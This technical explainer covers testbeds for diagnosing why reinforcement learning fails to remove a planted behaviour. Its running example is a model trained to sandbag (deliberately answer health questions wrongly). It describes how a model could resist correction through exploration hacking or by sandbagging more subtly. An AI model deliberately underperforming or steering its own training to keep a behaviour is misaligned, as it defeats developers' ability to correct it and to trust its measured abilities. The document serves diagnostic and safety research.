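# Planted-behaviour testbeds for checking diagnostics of reinforcement-learning failures

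## How reinforcement learning removes a behaviour, and where it can fail

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, both to build skills such as mathematics and coding and to remove unwanted behaviour. Sometimes the unwanted behaviour survives, and the developers have to work out which part of the training failed. Planted-behaviour testbeds are small experiments for checking the tools that diagnose these failures. Researchers train a model to have a known unwanted behaviour, deliberately break a known part of the training meant to remove it, and compare the tool's diagnosis with the cause they planted. No published testbed appears to do this for every part of training while also hiding the cause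 from the people who run the tool, so the evidence has to come from work that does only some of this.

In work reported in September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues took a language model they had fine-tuned to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained it with rewards that favoured correct answers. Throughout training, the prompt told the model to keep sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on health questions and to answer questions on all other subjects normally. Accuracy on the other subjects rose back towards the original model's level. Accuracy on health questions rose much more slowly, and the model was still sandbagging on them when training ended.

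A model may still get health questions wrong after training for several reasons. Health questions may have come up too rarely. The model may never have given a right answer that training could reinforce, or it may have given some and got no extra reward for them. Right answers may have earned more reward than wrong ones without changing the model's weights, or the weights may have changed in a way that helped only on the particular questions in the batch. These failures look the same from outside, but their remedies have little in common, so it helps to trace what happens between a question and a change in the model.

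### From a prompt to a change in the weights

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights determine the probability of each possible next token. In reinforcement learning the model is called the policy, and π(a | s) is the probability that it produces output a in response to prompt s. A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The model writes one or more complete outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt, and a reward function assigns each rollout a number. In mathematics the reward function can be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. For tasks without a key, it is usually a second model that either learned to predict human preferences or acts as a judge.

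The raw reward matters less than the advantage, A, which measures how much better a rollout's reward is than a baseline such as the average. The update then follows the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ A · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

J is the expected reward, and E is an average over prompts from the training set and rollouts from the model itself. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that rollout more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that multiplying this term by the advantage makes the rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and that the size of the advantage scales the step. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the rollout reduces noise without changing the average update. Because the rollouts come from the model itself, an answer it never produces never enters the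 average, however high its reward would have been.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of G rollouts from the same prompt and compares them with each other. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the advantage of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

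where r is the reward and std the standard deviation within the group. DeepSeek used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the method does not single out the sentence in which an answer went astray.

If all 16 rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, identifies this problem for prompts that the model always gets right. The same problem occurs with prompts that the model always gets wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls both cases "silent groups" and locates them mostly among the easiest and hardest prompts. A health question that a sandbagging model always answers wrongly provides no learning signal, just like a question that is too hard for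 it, even though the model could answer it correctly.

Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the model is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm from which GRPO descends, tracks the gap with the ratio ρ = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s), the output's probability now divided by its probability when the batch was written, and maximises

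min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where the developer chooses ε. When the advantage is positive, the objective rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1 + ε. Beyond that point the gradient is zero, so the rollout pushes ρ no higher. When the advantage is negative, the gradient is likewise zero once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Everywhere else the ordinary policy gradient applies, including where the probability has moved in the wrong direction. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can push a probability in the direction the advantage favours. It has no effect on the first gradient step, when ρ equals 1, and Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice. GRPO uses the same clipped objective. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions, so by the second portion the model had already changed and clipping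 could take effect.

The last ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. In the form Lambert uses, the reward becomes

r − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), where D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, which developers use to stop a model from producing strange text that happens to score well. (GRPO puts the penalty into the objective beside the advantage instead of subtracting it from the reward, but for much the same purpose.) The penalty can also preserve unwanted behaviour. Lambert shows that the policy that maximises the penalised reward is proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(r/β). After ideal training,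 the odds of a right answer over a wrong one are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the gap in reward. With a large β, that factor stays near 1, and the trained model keeps habits that the reference model already had. Many recent runs leave little room for this effect. DeepSeek set the coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, and Lambert notes that many training set-ups for reasoning models drop the penalty altogether.

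### Five stages, any of which can break

In a companion post on concepts, Brown, Kirch and colleagues arranged these steps into a causal chain of five stages, all of which have to work for reinforcement learning to remove a behaviour directly. They named the stages from the viewpoint of a model that is trying to keep the behaviour, so "execution failure" is a good outcome for the developer, and plainer names are easier to keep apart.

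| Original name | Plain name | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Sampling | Training includes prompts that bring out the behaviour |
| Execution failure | Deviation | On some of those prompts the model does something else |
| Reward change | Reward | Deviating earns a better reward than the behaviour does |
| Update | Update | The difference in reward moves the weights |
| Generalisation | Generalisation | The change carries over to prompts outside the batch |

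The chain maps fairly well onto the policy gradient. Sampling corresponds to the average E over prompts, and deviation to the average over rollouts. The reward stage supplies the advantage A. The update stage corresponds to what remains of the product after grouping, clipping and the KL penalty. The formula does not include generalisation, because it covers only the prompts that training draws.

Brown and colleagues developed the chain while studying exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an agent strategically altering its exploration during training to influence the result. The chain also applies when the agent has no such strategy, because a stage can fail through an ordinary flaw in the set-up. Deliberate resistance is the case where the model causes the failure or makes it worse.

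**Sampling.** Many behaviours are conditional, appearing only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Prompts that contain the trigger are called targeted prompts. If a model sandbags on biology and the training set has no biology questions, training does not directly address the sandbagging. The trigger can also be something less obvious that nobody thought to vary. Brown and colleagues imagine an agent that underperforms only when it believes the year is 2027 or later. Training prompts that all imply an earlier date would never elicit this behaviour. They distinguish how common the trigger is among possible inputs from how often it appears in training batches. A developer can change the batches quickly, but only if somebody knows the trigger.

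For reinforcement learning to remove a behaviour, the model must sometimes deviate from it, either by not attempting it or by attempting it and failing. Easy behaviours produce few deviations. A model can follow "always pick answer A" perfectly without any thought, whereas "pick a wrong answer" requires working out which answers are wrong, so mistakes are more likely. When deviations are too rare, the usual cause is that the model's outputs vary too little, for instance because earlier fine-tuning was very thorough or because the developer set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, too low. Jang and colleagues describe the limiting case for GRPO, in which a deterministic policy produces identical rollouts with equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty acts on the weights.

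**Reward.** A deviation from the behaviour helps only if it earns a higher reward. This stage would fail if the answer key had errors in its health section, or if the judge were too weak to notice a bad argument. Coarse rewards do less damage. For example, a pass-or-fail score gives no credit to a rollout that failed but was better than the others. Brown and colleagues summarise this stage as the covariance between the reward and the model's propensity for the behaviour. They consider correction very unlikely when that covariance is close to zero, whatever the reason.

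Reinforcement learning can sometimes raise accuracy even when the reward carries no information about which answers are correct. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of the open model OLMo-2 on mathematics with randomly assigned rewards. One version, from shortly after the start of its second phase of training, went from 13.5% to 80% accuracy in the best of 16 runs, although the average gain over those runs was only 4.5 percentage points. A slightly earlier version, given the same rollouts and rewards, gained 0.6 points on average. Mao and colleagues planted no bad habit, so applying their result to sandbagging is an inference, but a sandbagging model also has an ability that it is not using. If the inference holds, recovery on health questions would not prove that the reward was sound, and a researcher who scrambles the reward on purpose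 cannot assume that the sandbagging will survive.

Even when rewards differ, the update may not change the weights by much. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that too low a clip ratio cuts off the gradient for a significant number of tokens and harms performance, while too high a ratio risks instability. DeepSeek set this ratio, ε, to 10 in the first stage of training for the released model. At that setting, an action's probability can rise elevenfold before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, and the lower limit never applies because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. A low clip ratio hinders rare actions most, since the same proportional increase adds little to a tiny probability. In very long rollouts, such as debates or coding sessions, a single reward at the end also makes it hard for the algorithm to assign credit to the move that earned it.

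Silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, make failures at the update stage hard to distinguish from failures at neighbouring stages. Brown and colleagues list small groups as a flaw of the update stage because they often miss a rare deviation. But rewards within a group are also equal when the model never deviates, or when it deviates and the reward function ignores the difference. The training log shows identical rewards in all three cases, so a tool needs the text of the rollouts as well to separate them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends dynamic sampling, a popular fix from DAPO that discards silent groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. The guide presents this as solving the problem of silent groups. Dynamic sampling is reasonable for efficiency, but it can hide a persistent behaviour, because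 the discarded prompts include every health question on which the model always sandbags, and the remaining batch looks healthy.

**Generalisation.** An update can fix the behaviour on the prompts in the batch without changing it on others. If a model sandbags in a different way on each of several tasks, training may correct one and leave the others intact. A single strategy shared across the tasks would be easier to remove, since an update against it on one task should weaken it on all of them. Brown and colleagues classed their own health-question puzzle as a generalisation failure. With the instruction to sandbag in place, improvement on other subjects largely stopped carrying over to health.

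### What the chain leaves out

The five stages cover direct correction, in which training reinforces rollouts without the behaviour and penalises rollouts with it. A behaviour can also fade indirectly, through training on seemingly unrelated rollouts. Brown and colleagues set this indirect route aside as harder to analyse, but when they removed the instruction to sandbag, training on non-health questions alone restored accuracy on health questions almost completely. A behaviour may therefore disappear even when a broken stage prevents direct correction.

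The chain also assumes an algorithm that needs rollouts both with and without the behaviour to train the model away from it, as GRPO and PPO do when run in the usual way. Plain REINFORCE does not strictly need both, because a penalty on every sampled rollout makes whatever the model just did less likely, even if it did the same thing each time. If the model never deviated from the behaviour, GRPO could not remove it, but plain REINFORCE would only be slower.

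Even when every step in the chain works, the result can be misleading. If the judge penalises only clumsy attempts at sandbagging, training favours skilful attempts as well as honest answers. Brown and colleagues caution that this may make the behaviour subtler instead of rarer, so a fall in detected cases does not show that the model sandbags less often.

### Planted behaviours, planted faults and diagnostics

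A diagnostic is any procedure that identifies the stage that failed by examining training logs, outputs or weights, or by rerunning part of the training. The idea comes from software engineering, where a standard sequence is to detect an abnormality, diagnose its source, then repair it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe this sequence in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* and observe that, for reinforcement learning on language models, diagnosis still depends on experts inspecting curves and sampled outputs by hand.

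A testbed provides cases with known answers for checking a diagnostic. It is a small training set-up with a planted behaviour, a planted fault and a record of both. The planted behaviour is what the model does wrong, such as answering health questions incorrectly. The planted fault is a deliberate break at one stage of training, such as removing the health questions from the training set, meant to let the behaviour survive. Researchers can combine one behaviour with five different faults in five runs. A good diagnostic should then identify a different fault in each run, even though the model's misconduct looks alike in all of them.

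Existing work often plants either a behaviour or a training fault, but not both. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform on biosecurity and AI-research tasks, then tried to recover the hidden ability using ordinary reinforcement learning with no planted fault. Such models are called model organisms, meaning models built to show a specific behaviour so that researchers can study it. Zhang and colleagues broke steps of training while it ran and tested whether a tool could identify the fault. In one of these faults, an "update freeze", effective updates nearly vanish although the run continues. They did not study whether a particular bad habit would outlive the training.

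The separation is less clean in practice. The models of Jang and colleagues resist training by avoiding the actions that would earn a high reward, so the planted behaviour itself breaks the deviation stage. If a testbed added a faulty reward to such a model, a diagnostic that reported "deviation" would be marked wrong even though it had identified a real cause. The record therefore has to list both the stage that the researchers broke and any stages that the behaviour itself disrupts.

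A planted fault also has to change the run's behaviour. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), which concerns faults inside the components of a neural network, applies a two-step check that would suit reinforcement learning too. It first confirms that the intended change took place, then that the faulty run behaves differently from a matched clean run with the same random seeds. If the fault is meant to make a behaviour persist, the clean run must also lose that behaviour. If sandbagging survives in the clean run as well, the planted fault did not cause it to persist, and the answer key is wrong. The clean run can also serve as a negative control, on which a sound diagnostic should report no broken stage.

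### How the authors looked for the broken stage

Brown and colleagues recommend first using training metrics and other statistics to determine which stage is failing. The next step is to examine the properties that underlie that stage, such as batch composition for sampling or group size for the update. The last is to change those properties and see whether the rate of the behaviour changes.

They had worked through their own puzzle in essentially this way before they had the chain to guide them. They knew that the batches contained health questions, so sampling was sound. In the transcripts, the model often leaked its reasons for choosing a wrong answer, so its attempts were going wrong and there was deviation. To check the reward, they had another language model, which did not know about the sandbagging instruction, tag a large number of transcripts by their features. Transcripts with leaks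 tended to get lower scores from the judge. Compliance with the instruction on health questions fell during training, so updates were reaching the weights. This left generalisation as the remaining possible explanation.

That is an argument by elimination, so it is no more certain than its least certain exclusion. The repair also leaves some doubt. Brown and colleagues diagnosed a problem with generalisation, but they eroded the behaviour by changing the sampling, putting more health questions into each batch. From the repair alone, one could reasonably conclude that the model had needed more practice on health. Their case for generalisation rests on a comparison in which the model was not instructed to sandbag, and the mix of questions made no difference to how fast accuracy recovered. Because they had planted the behaviour but no fault, they had no recorded cause to check their conclusion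 against, and they acknowledge that their explanation may not be the best one.

They also say that generating and testing their hypotheses took a long time, and that building the model themselves gave them "an unfair advantage relative to real-world situations". They had chosen the behaviour, knew that health was the trigger, and could set the share of health questions in a batch. A developer with a misbehaving production model may know only that some answers are worse than they should be, and would first have to discover that health questions trigger them.

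## What a planted fault can show, worked through on a small policy

Brown and colleagues had to argue by elimination because nobody had recorded the true cause of their model's sandbagging. In a policy with only two weights, a researcher can plant a known cause by breaking one stage at a time, then work out by hand what the training log would contain. This can't predict how large an effect will be in a language model, but the arithmetic is exact, and it shows which faults a researcher could tell apart using the log under ideal conditions.

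### A policy with two weights

The policy takes either a good action or a bad one. On plain prompts, the log-odds of the bad action (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the good action's) are w. On targeted prompts they are w + v, where v is the effect of the trigger. With w = −4.6 and v = 6.8, the policy takes the bad action on 1% of plain prompts and 90% of targeted ones, much like a model that sandbags on health questions and answers the rest properly. The good action earns a reward of 1 and the bad action 0. Each batch has 100 plain and 100 targeted prompts with eight rollouts each, and training uses GRPO's advantage.

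*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly the same policy, with a single log-odds and no trigger. It showed that the expected update is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference between the two actions' average advantages, where p is the probability of the bad action. The expected update is therefore zero if the policy always takes the same action or if the reward is the same for both actions.

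In a clean run, the 800 targeted rollouts contain about 80 good actions. In a group with one good action and seven bad ones, the good rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and each bad one gets −0.38. Together they push both v and w down by the step size times 0.33, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Silent groups add nothing. Averaged over all targeted groups, the downward push on v is 0.21 times the step size, so the behaviour fades.

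### Breaking each stage in turn

Sampling is the easiest stage to break. If a researcher removes the targeted prompts, no rollout depends on v, so its gradient is exactly zero and it stays at 6.8. The shared weight w still falls, which makes the bad action somewhat less likely on targeted prompts, but the plain prompts provide little further training signal. To bring the bad action on targeted prompts down to 50%, w would have to fall by a further 2.2. By then the policy would take the bad action in only about one plain rollout in 900, and fewer than 1% of plain groups would be mixed. The log would still look better than the clean run's, because mean reward starts at 0.99, compared with about 0.55 when half the prompts are targeted.

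To break deviation, the researcher raises v until the policy almost never slips. With n rollouts per prompt, the probability of a mixed group is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. *PATS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, derives this formula and proves that it peaks at p = 1/2. Near p = 1, mixed groups become very rare.

| Probability of the bad action | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Average push on v, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 64 rollouts |
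|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.21 | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 0.026 | 47% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.0026 | 6.2% |

A behaviour rate of 99.9% gives about one-eightieth of the push that 90% does, though the two look close on a chart. Larger groups help, but 64 rollouts per prompt take eight times as much compute as eight. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups carry no gradient, which is about 8.3% for groups of eight. It also reports training in which 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point.

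These figures assume that rollouts are independent and that every targeted prompt has the same p. Real prompts vary, which is one reason *PATS* leaves practical thresholds to experiment. Suppose the policy always takes the bad action on nine-tenths of the targeted prompts and never on the remaining tenth. Its overall rate is still 90%, but no group is mixed. A developer therefore has to count the mixed groups rather than infer their share from the average behaviour rate.

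A fault in the reward stage is harder to notice. Suppose a judge penalises the bad action only with probability c and otherwise gives it full reward. The expected reward for the bad action is then 1 − c, and the gap between the two actions shrinks from 1 to c. With c = 0.1, the average push on v falls from 0.21 to 0.021, but the share of mixed groups only falls from 57% to 53%. In a batch of 100 targeted groups, chance alone moves that share by about five percentage points, so a developer watching it would not notice the fault. Most of the mixed groups now arise because the judge scores the bad action inconsistently, and their updates largely cancel out. If the developer labels each rollout's action, however, they can estimate the reward gap from the same batch to within about 0.01.

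Rad and colleagues found that the course of learning depends on this gap, which they call J. It is the rate at which the judge rewards good actions minus the rate at which it rewards bad ones. A positive J below 1 only slows learning, a J of zero stalls it, and a negative J reverses it. They tested the boundary at zero by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

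They conclude that an unreliable reward changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) agrees that false rewards weaken the advantage signal, but concludes that training then settles at a worse point. In the two-weight policy, a KL penalty is enough to produce a worse end point. Suppose the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, a hundred times DeepSeek's setting, and the reference model takes the bad action 90% of the time. By the formula for ideal training under the penalty, the policy ends up taking the bad action 0.04% of the time with a full reward gap, but 77% of the time with a gap of 0.1, however long training lasts. The same lax judge can therefore cause either a delay or a permanent failure, depending on the penalty coefficient, which is set in the update stage.

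Clipping can slow the update. In an example from *DAPO*, a clip ratio of 0.2 allows an action with probability 0.01 to rise only to 0.012 in one batch. At that rate, raising the good action from 0.01 to 0.9 takes ln 90 / ln 1.2, or about 25 batches. With the upper limit of 0.28 that *DAPO* adopted, it takes about 18. A run of several hundred batches would be long enough in either case.

Clipping also doesn't strictly bound how far one batch can move the two-weight policy. Once the good action's probability passes 0.012, the good rollouts stop contributing to the gradient. The bad rollouts in the same group still have negative advantages, and the bad action's probability has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.988, well inside the clipping limit. They keep raising the good action's probability, with a gradient about 1% of the original size. With enough gradient steps on the same batch, they could raise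 it to 0.208 before clipping stopped them too.

In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved the general result that the gradient from the rest of the batch can push an already clipped probability ratio further out if it points the same way. They found this condition in 25% to 45% of samples on benchmark tasks, and ratios exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks, against a nominal limit of 1.2. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) repeats the warning for language models.

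Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect on learning when steps are small compared with the clip limits. Tightening the clip ratio in such a run may therefore plant no fault, so the log should record how many rollouts were clipped. Cutting the step size to a thousandth of its original value breaks the update stage more reliably. The weights then hardly move, while rewards and advantages still look healthy.

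To show generalisation, we need a policy that also takes the bad action on plain prompts, because training on prompts it already handles well produces no correction that could carry over to targeted ones. Let w be 0 and v be 2.2, so that the policy takes the bad action on 50% of plain prompts and 90% of targeted ones. Suppose training on plain prompts alone lowers the plain rate to 1%. The trigger's weight has not changed, so the odds of the bad action on targeted prompts are still nine times the odds on plain ones, and the targeted rate falls from 90% to about 8%.

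Without the shared weight, targeted prompts have their own log-odds, starting at 2.2. The same training leaves their rate at 90% because it includes no targeted prompts, an omission that did little harm when the weight was shared. The two runs have identical training logs because both logs contain only plain prompts, so only a separate test on targeted prompts reveals the difference.

### Telling the faults apart

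In every faulty run, the policy still takes the bad action on roughly 90% or more of targeted prompts after the clean run has begun to improve. The behaviour rate can therefore be used to detect a fault, but it is of little use for identifying which fault it is. The other readings differ more between faulty runs. The last column gives the average downward push on v from each targeted group, as a multiple of the normal step size.

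| Planted fault | Good actions on targeted prompts | Reward gap | Mixed targeted groups | Push on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 800 | 1 | 57% | 0.21 |
| Sampling: no targeted prompts | No rollouts | Unknown | No groups | 0 |
| Deviation: bad action at 99.9% | About 1 of 800 | 1, but hard to measure | 0.8% | 0.0026 |
| Reward: penalty with probability 0.1 | 80 of 800 | 0.1 | 53% | 0.021 |
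| Reward: no penalty at all | 80 of 800 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Update: step size cut to a thousandth | 80 of 800 | 1 | 57% | 0.0002 |
| Generalisation: no shared weight, plain prompts only | No rollouts | Unknown | No groups | 0 |

The share of mixed groups is a common health check, but here it misleads in both directions. It is nearly as high with a judge that penalises one bad action in ten as in the clean run. It falls to zero with a judge that penalises nothing, and it is also close to zero when the policy never deviates. The developer can tell those last two runs apart only from the rollouts. Under the judge that penalises nothing, about 80 rollouts contain a good action, which earned no more than the bad ones. A frozen update is harder to spot this way because its rollouts and rewards look exactly like those at the start of the clean run. To detect it, the developer has to compare the weights,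 or the probabilities of fixed outputs, before and after a batch.

No reading in the table distinguishes the sampling fault from the generalisation fault. That requires another run to test whether improvement on plain prompts carries over once the planted behaviour is absent. Brown and colleagues relied on a similar comparison when they concluded that generalisation was at fault.

An early break can also hide a later one. Without targeted prompts, there are no good actions to count and no reward gap to measure, so the log would not show it if the judge were useless on health questions. Nearly the same thing happens when the policy rarely deviates from the bad action. If it takes the bad action 99.9% of the time, about 45% of batches contain no good action on any targeted prompt, and in most of the others the estimate of the average reward for good actions rests on one or two rollouts. Failing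 to find a reward fault under these conditions is not evidence that the reward is sound.

Planting two faults at once makes this worse. When the 99.9% policy is combined with the judge that penalises one bad action in ten, 56.9% of groups are mixed, against 57.0% in the clean run, although the push on v is about 900 times weaker. The erratic judge replaces the missing deviations with meaningless differences in reward, so a tool that watches for silent groups would pass this run as healthy.

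| Repair | Push on v |
|---|---|
| Neither fault | 0.00023 |
| Reward only | 0.0026 |
| Deviation only | 0.021 |
| Both | 0.21 |

Either repair alone speeds up the correction but leaves it at least ten times slower than in the clean run. Within a normal training budget, the behaviour could persist after either repair is made alone, and a tester who recorded only whether it had disappeared would wrongly rule out both real causes. Testbeds therefore need some runs with pairs of faults, and diagnostics need to be able to identify more than one fault in a run.

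Multiple faults may be common outside the laboratory. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested four diagnostic tools on 22 faulty neural networks. Software-testing researchers had made 13 of these by planting one fault in each. The other nine came from real programming problems and had an average of 2.7 known faults. The networks did classification and prediction without reinforcement learning, but the difference suggests that tools should not be tested only on single faults.

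### Negative controls and repair tests

A diagnostic that reports a fault in every run will catch all the planted ones. Negative controls, the matched runs without a planted fault, reveal its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark with 768 faulty runs and only 11 normal ones. A tool that always reported a fault would correctly say whether one was present in 98.6% of those runs. A tool that raised no alarm on the 11 normal runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence. The imbalance matters less if the aim is to tell one fault from another, but a developer also needs to know how often the tool will report a fault that is not there.

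A control can share its prompts, starting weights and random seeds with the faulty run, but the two will produce different rollouts once the fault changes the first update. Runs can also diverge by chance when deviations are rare. Two runs of the 99.9% policy with the same setup can differ because one produced a good action in its first batch and the other did not. Separating the fault's effect from this chance variation requires several matched pairs.

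Researchers can test the update stage with a more tightly controlled design. Mao and colleagues gave two versions of OLMo-2 the same saved rollouts and rewards, and started both with identical weights in the small add-on module that training adjusts, so any difference in outcome had to come from the versions themselves. In a testbed, a researcher could use the same method to hold sampling, deviation and reward fixed and break only the update.

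Some controls should contain a harmless change. For example, adding 5 to every reward raises the whole reward curve by 5 but leaves every advantage unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the group average. A tool that reports a fault in the reward stage here has only detected that the run is unusual.

In a repair test, the tester fixes only the stage that the diagnostic names, reruns training and checks whether the behaviour disappears. *Plumbline* (2026), which traces faults in the training of large language models, uses such a rerun as its final step. An AI agent first works from the failed job's records, choosing at each level the least demanding test that could reject its current hypothesis. The job then runs again with one change and without debugging tools. The less demanding tests matter because full reruns are slow and expensive, and trying every possible repair at full scale would leave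 little need for a diagnostic.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) turns the idea into a score for a related problem, failures of AI agents on multi-step tasks. A model reads the record of a failed task and proposes changing one action, and the researchers replay the task with that change to see whether it now succeeds. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points for repairs attributable to its change. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. These may have been hard to diagnose, but changing one action would also not be enough to repair a failure with two independent causes.

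A successful repair can still mislead, because rerunning training may help for unrelated reasons. Mao and colleagues trained one version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the prompts contained only random tokens, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction apparently allowed training to bring out an ability the model already had. If a tester replaced a faulty judge, retrained such a model and saw accuracy jump in one run, they could easily be wrong to blame the judge.

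A sham repair guards against this error. The tester makes a change of similar size that leaves the suspected fault in place, such as swapping the faulty judge for another with the same fault. If the behaviour disappears in all three repaired runs and persists in all three sham runs, chance alone would produce that split one time in 20. With five runs of each, the chance falls to one in 252. Ten runs of a full-sized model may cost too much, which is a good reason to do this work in small testbeds.

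### Scoring a diagnostic fault by fault

A single accuracy figure conceals which faults a tool confuses. A confusion table has a row for each planted cause and a column for each cause that the tool names, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. To see how it works, take a simple diagnostic that reads only the number of targeted prompts and the share of mixed groups among them. If the behaviour has gone, it reports nothing. If there are no targeted prompts, it names sampling. If fewer than 10% of targeted groups are mixed, it names deviation, and in all other cases it names the update. Applied to the seven runs of the two-weight policy, it gives these results:

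| Planted | None | Sampling | Deviation | Reward | Update | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | | | | |
| Sampling | | 1 | | | | |
| Deviation | | | 1 | | | |
| Reward | | | 1 | | 1 | |
| Update | | | | | 1 | |
| Generalisation | | 1 | | | | |

The tool is right in four runs out of seven, but the reward row of the table shows that it missed both reward faults, in two different ways. More runs of the same kind would not help, because the tool does not measure which action earned which reward.

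Each column shows how far a developer can trust a given verdict. When this tool identifies the update as the fault, it is right half the time. That figure depends on the mix of faults the researchers planted. If lax judges were nine times as common as frozen updates in production, the same verdict would be right only one time in ten. A tool's success rate within each row carries over better to a new mix of faults, provided that the real faults of each kind resemble the planted ones. Later benchmarks measure real diagnostics this way, and their scores vary widely between kinds of fault.

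### Several valid fixes for one fault

The generalisation run raises a problem for the answer key. The researcher removed the shared weight, and the diagnostic returned "sampling", which is wrong according to the key. But that diagnosis would pass a repair test, because adding targeted prompts to the batches would remove the behaviour, much as extra health questions weakened the sandbagging that Brown and colleagues studied.

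A lax judge shows even more clearly that a repair can work without changing the part that was faulty. With a penalty probability of 0.1, the average push on v is a tenth of its normal size. Multiplying the step size by ten restores that average almost exactly, so a diagnostic that blamed too small a step size would also pass the repair test, at least on average. The larger steps would also magnify the judge's random errors, and the judge would still leave most bad actions unpenalised in any later training.

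Humbatova and colleagues measured how much this matters when scoring diagnostic tools. For each faulty network, they searched for fixes other than the known one. Their program started from the faulty version, changed one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, trained each variant ten times and kept those whose average performance matched or beat the known fix. After up to 48 hours of searching per fault, they found an average of 69 alternative fixes for the artificial faults and 28 for the real ones. They found none for four of the 22 faults.

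Each tool's score was its recall, the share of the faults in the answer key that it identified. DeepFD, the best tool, had an average recall of 0.31 against the original key and 0.61 when the alternative fixes also counted. About half of the higher figure therefore came from accepting more than one answer.

The scoring behind the higher figure is generous, however. For each fault, Humbatova and colleagues took the tool's best recall over all the accepted answers, so a longer list of answers gives more chances of a match. DeepFD also named three or four of its five possible causes for 12 of the 13 artificial faults. The planted cause was among those five possible causes for nine of the 13 faults, and DeepFD named it for four of them. Picking the same number of causes at random would have found it about five times. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a score needs a comparison with guessing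 and a penalty for naming too many causes. Precision, the share of named causes that are correct, provides such a penalty, and DeepFD's was 0.41 even with the alternative answers included.

A testbed can avoid much of this trouble by keeping two scores. The first records whether the diagnostic identified the stage that the researchers broke. The second records whether its proposed repair removed the behaviour, what the repair required, and what else it changed. A developer in a hurry may care mainly about the second score, but the first matters more if the same judge or training code will be used again, because a fault that was only compensated for will return. The answer key should also list in advance any other stage whose repair is known to work, so that nobody decides whether to count it after seeing the tool's answer.

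### Causes that are not on the list

Most diagnostics choose from a fixed list of causes, and testbeds usually plant only causes from that list. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time in such a test. If 60% of real failures have causes outside the list, the tool can be right only on the other 40%, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. Even a tool that was always right on listed causes would reach only 40%.

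In the study by Humbatova and colleagues, four of the artificial faults had planted causes that DeepFD's list of possible causes did not include. Three involved badly chosen starting weights, and the fourth was a fault in regularisation, a technique for keeping a network's weights small. DeepFD still reported three or four causes from its list for each fault. Some of these matched alternative fixes that the search had found, so the advice was not always useless. But users could not tell from the output that the true cause was not on the list.

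A "none of these" option would help if the tool used it well. Suppose the tool correctly chose it for half of the unlisted failures, but also chose it by mistake for some listed ones, lowering its accuracy on those from 90% to 80%. Its overall accuracy would rise from 36% to 62%. For the unlisted failures it identified, the developer would still have to find the cause, but would not lose days repairing the wrong stage.

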